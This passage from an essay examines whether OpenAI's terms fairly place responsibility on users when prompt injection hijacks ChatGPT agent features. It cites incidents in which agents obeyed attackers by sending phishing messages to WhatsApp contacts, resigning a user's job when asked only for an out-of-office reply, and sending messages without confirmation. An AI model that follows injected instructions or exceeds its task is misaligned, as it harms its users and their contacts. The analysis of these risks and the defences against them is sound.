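The Terms of Use that took effect in January 2026 contain no clause about agents. They make the user responsible for "all activities that occur under your account", in a passage mainly about registration and not sharing passwords. OpenAI's business terms likewise make a customer responsible for everyone who uses the customer's accounts. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* reminds users that its policies bar phishing and impersonation, which the WhatsApp attack made the user's agent carry out. It does not address cases where an attacker's instructions made the agent break the rules.

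After Atlas had closed, OpenAI added a section on "Dots and Agentic Features" to its service terms. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates the addition to 30 September 2026 and describes dots as autonomous agents. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give the agents, and "are responsible for actions [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also provide oversight appropriate to the task, and they are responsible for transactions. If a purchase goes wrong, OpenAI tells them to raise it promptly with their bank or payment provider.

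It is unclear how far this applies to prompt injection, because OpenAI does not mention attackers in the section. An agent that forwards tax documents to a thief is arguably not acting on the user's behalf. But "on your behalf" could also limit only the content an agent shares, or mean using the user's accounts, in which case the user is responsible for the theft. The older clause on account activity has no such qualifier and seems to cover the theft either way. ConductAtlas summarises the new section as making users "liable" for the transactions, which is stronger than OpenAI's word "responsible", but it labels its summaries as machine-generated, and they are not a lawyer's opinion.

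### What falls to the user, and whether that is fair

OpenAI had already advised users to do most of this. In November and December 2025 it told them to limit the agent's signed-in access, review confirmation requests carefully and give explicit instructions. The September 2026 terms make oversight a contractual duty for users, including "setting clear instructions and appropriate limits and reviewing actions and communications."

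OpenAI's case for leaving this to users rests on informed choice. In February 2026 it wrote that some people may be comfortable with the risks of the labelled features, and that it is important for them to be able "to decide whether and how to use them". In December 2025 it described being "clear-eyed about that tradeoff" as part of building responsibly. The argument has considerable merit. Only the user knows whether a mailbox contains tax records or shopping receipts, and someone who uses the agent to compare public prices in logged-out mode risks little. Keeping quiet about the flaw would have left everyone worse off. On OpenAI's own account, waiting to release the agent until prompt injection was solved would probably have meant never releasing it.

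The critics doubt that ordinary users can make this choice well. Nolan reports Eriksen's view that people are handing authority to a system whose designers gave it neither strong isolation nor clear limits on what it may do. Willison called this an "unfair burden". He also pointed out that an AI system faces no consequences for abusing a user's trust. The company that built the system could face them instead, but its terms cap what it would pay at roughly the price of a subscription.

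The "as is" terms would have left users with the losses from attacks even if Stuckey had never posted, so OpenAI's admission did not shift those losses onto them. The admission does show that the company knew attacks would get through when it began charging for agent mode. If OpenAI had to refund every unauthorised order, it would have a direct financial reason to put more of its limits in code, as it did with Amazon's purchase button. Under the present terms, its main reasons are to protect its reputation and keep customers. These matter, but less when victims are scattered and may never learn why an email left their account.

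Whether the burden on users is fair also depends on the advice. Most people can limit sign-ins, and this works because an agent that is not signed in to a bank cannot move money there. But OpenAI has made this advice harder to follow by building password management and lasting logins into the browsers that replaced Atlas. Narrow instructions help less than they appear to. In the December exploit, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but the agent resigned for them. Reviewing confirmations works only if the agent asks for confirmation, and in Zenity's test Atlas sent messages without asking.

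A user could follow all of OpenAI's advice for a task that requires email access and still lose documents to an attacker. OpenAI's terms make no exception for that user. Atlas users would also need some idea of the risk to make an informed choice, but OpenAI warned them without saying how often attacks succeed.

Informed choice applies least to the contacts who received the WhatsApp message, since they had not accepted any terms and could not have seen a label in the sender's settings.
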